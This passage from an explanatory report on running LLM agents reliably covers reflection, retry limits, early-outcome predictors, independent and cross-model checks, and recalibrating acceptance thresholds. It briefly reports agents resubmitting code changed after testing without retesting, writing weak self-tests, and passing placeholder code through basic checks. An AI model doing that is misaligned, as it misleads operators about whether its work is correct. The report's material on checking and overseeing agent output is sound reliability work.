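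Reflection raised the success rate on the shorter tasks that Zhang and colleagues chose, from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop. On ALFWorld, it turned 14.3% of runs from failure to success and 3.6% from success to failure. (Zhang and colleagues describe these as shares of the failed and successful runs respectively, but they match the 10.7-point gain only as shares of all runs.) Confidence often rose more after reflection in runs that went on to fail than in those that succeeded, so a rise in confidence is poor evidence that the agent has solved the problem.

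Retrying helps only if another attempt might turn out differently. On BrowseComp, gpt-oss-120b answered 33.8% of questions correctly in one attempt and 70.3% at least once in ten, so retrying could help on many questions. But GPT-5 made the same mistake in all five attempts at the Astropy repair, so a sixth would probably have been no better.

Each retry also adds another chance of accepting a wrong answer. In the example of 1,000 runs, the stronger signal passes 23% of failures. On a task the agent can never solve, the chance of accepting a wrong output within four independent attempts is 1 − 0.77⁴, or 65%. Within ten attempts it is 93%. An operator should therefore limit the number of retries, test the whole retry procedure instead of a single attempt, and send the task to a person when the limit is reached.

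Other systems save compute by predicting the outcome from the agent's behaviour and stopping early. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stopped about 35% of runs early on SWE-bench Verified, which saved 26% of all steps, and 95% of its predictions were right. But the predictor had learned from other agents' attempts at the same benchmark and could use details of the correct repairs, neither of which an operator has for new work.

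*Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a predictor on new tasks from three benchmarks. The predictor stopped 45% of runs early on one benchmark, with 84% of its predictions right, and 37% on another, with 90% right. It did little better than chance on the third, a set of simulated medical consultations. An operator would need to test such a predictor on their own kind of task before letting it stop runs.

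### Adding an independent check

Checking outputs against evidence from outside the agent can catch errors that confidence misses. Suppose a check passes 80% of good outputs and rejects 90% of bad ones. Of the 392 runs accepted by the stronger signal, the check would pass 185 right and 16 wrong, so 92% of the accepted work would be correct. This assumes that the check is equally good at catching errors the agent was confident about. If it caught only half of those, about 80 wrong outputs would remain and 70% of the accepted work would be correct.

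Models can agree with each other and still be wrong. Before the work began, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed on whether a repair would succeed for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) found that how much errors depend on each other also changes with the acceptance threshold. An operator should therefore measure a second check's error rate on the runs that the first signal accepts, because those are the runs the check will be used on.

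Tests written by the agent are a weak check because they can repeat its misunderstanding. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to simulate how solid objects move and deform, and tested it only on a regular cube. The tests passed, but the program failed on a distorted shape. In 15 cases (6%), agents changed their code after testing and submitted it without testing again. An operator can spot this in the log without understanding the code.

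Using a different model for the second review can catch more errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested this on code and documents with planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while a fresh review by that model and one by another model together found 56.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the same-model reviews came from older data that the researchers could not fully verify.

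A second check can catch faults that the first one misses. In *More with Less* (2026), AI systems translated scientific programs. A basic check compiled and ran each translation and examined its output. An AI verifier then judged all 999 translations, including those that had failed the basic check, and rejected 117 that had passed it. The most common fault was placeholder code, with 31 cases.

Many checkers reject too much good work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a reviewing agent that could run code accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check agents' work. Those programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. Sending rejected outputs to a person takes the operator some time, but deleting them automatically loses the good work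 among them.

The software around a check can fail too. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the test harness ran every test without its inputs, so some tests failed on any program, including the reference solution. This fault accounted for 282 of the 323 tests the researchers had counted as invalid. Running each check on work known to be correct would expose such a fault before it blocks any good work.

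### When the tasks, model or harness change

A threshold can stop working when the tasks change. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their best method to six new sets of questions without changing its threshold, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a new threshold chosen for those questions, the method could accept only 21% of answers while meeting the 95% accuracy target, down from 62%. Part of the fall came because the model answered only 65% of the new questions correctly, compared with 81% of the old ones.

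The effect of a new model is less predictable. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, trained an outcome predictor on nine models' software repairs and tested it on a tenth, leaving out each of the ten models in turn. When the predictor was at least 95% confident of success, its average confidence was only 2 percentage points too high across all the models. For GPT-5 mini, however, it was about 97% confident but right only 78% of the time. Most of that gap remained after Cao adjusted for the model's success rate. Large errors occurred in only a few cases, but an operator can't tell in advance whether a new model will be one of them.

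Reusing a threshold is probably riskier after replacing the model that produces the score than after replacing only the agent. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) studied models that decide when to offer a user help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold across six of them. In the worst case, using one model's threshold on another lowered F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, by 28 points. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) found an average loss of only 0.4 points when it carried a threshold from four language models to a fifth. In that experiment, a separate trigger seems to have produced the scores, and only the agent behind it changed.

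There is less evidence on harnesses. Shi and colleagues tested their predictor on unseen pairings of model and harness, and its estimates of each agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified were off by an average of 1.1 points. The test covered only familiar tasks and didn't separate the effect of changing the harness from that of changing the model. A harness can greatly alter some signals, as the question rates in NullClaw showed, so a threshold based on questions needs retesting whenever the harness changes.

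Alves and Vermeersch also recommend that people keep reviewing some of the high-confidence outputs. Otherwise, the operator learns the outcomes of flagged runs only and never records the errors that pass the threshold. If 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one wrong output.
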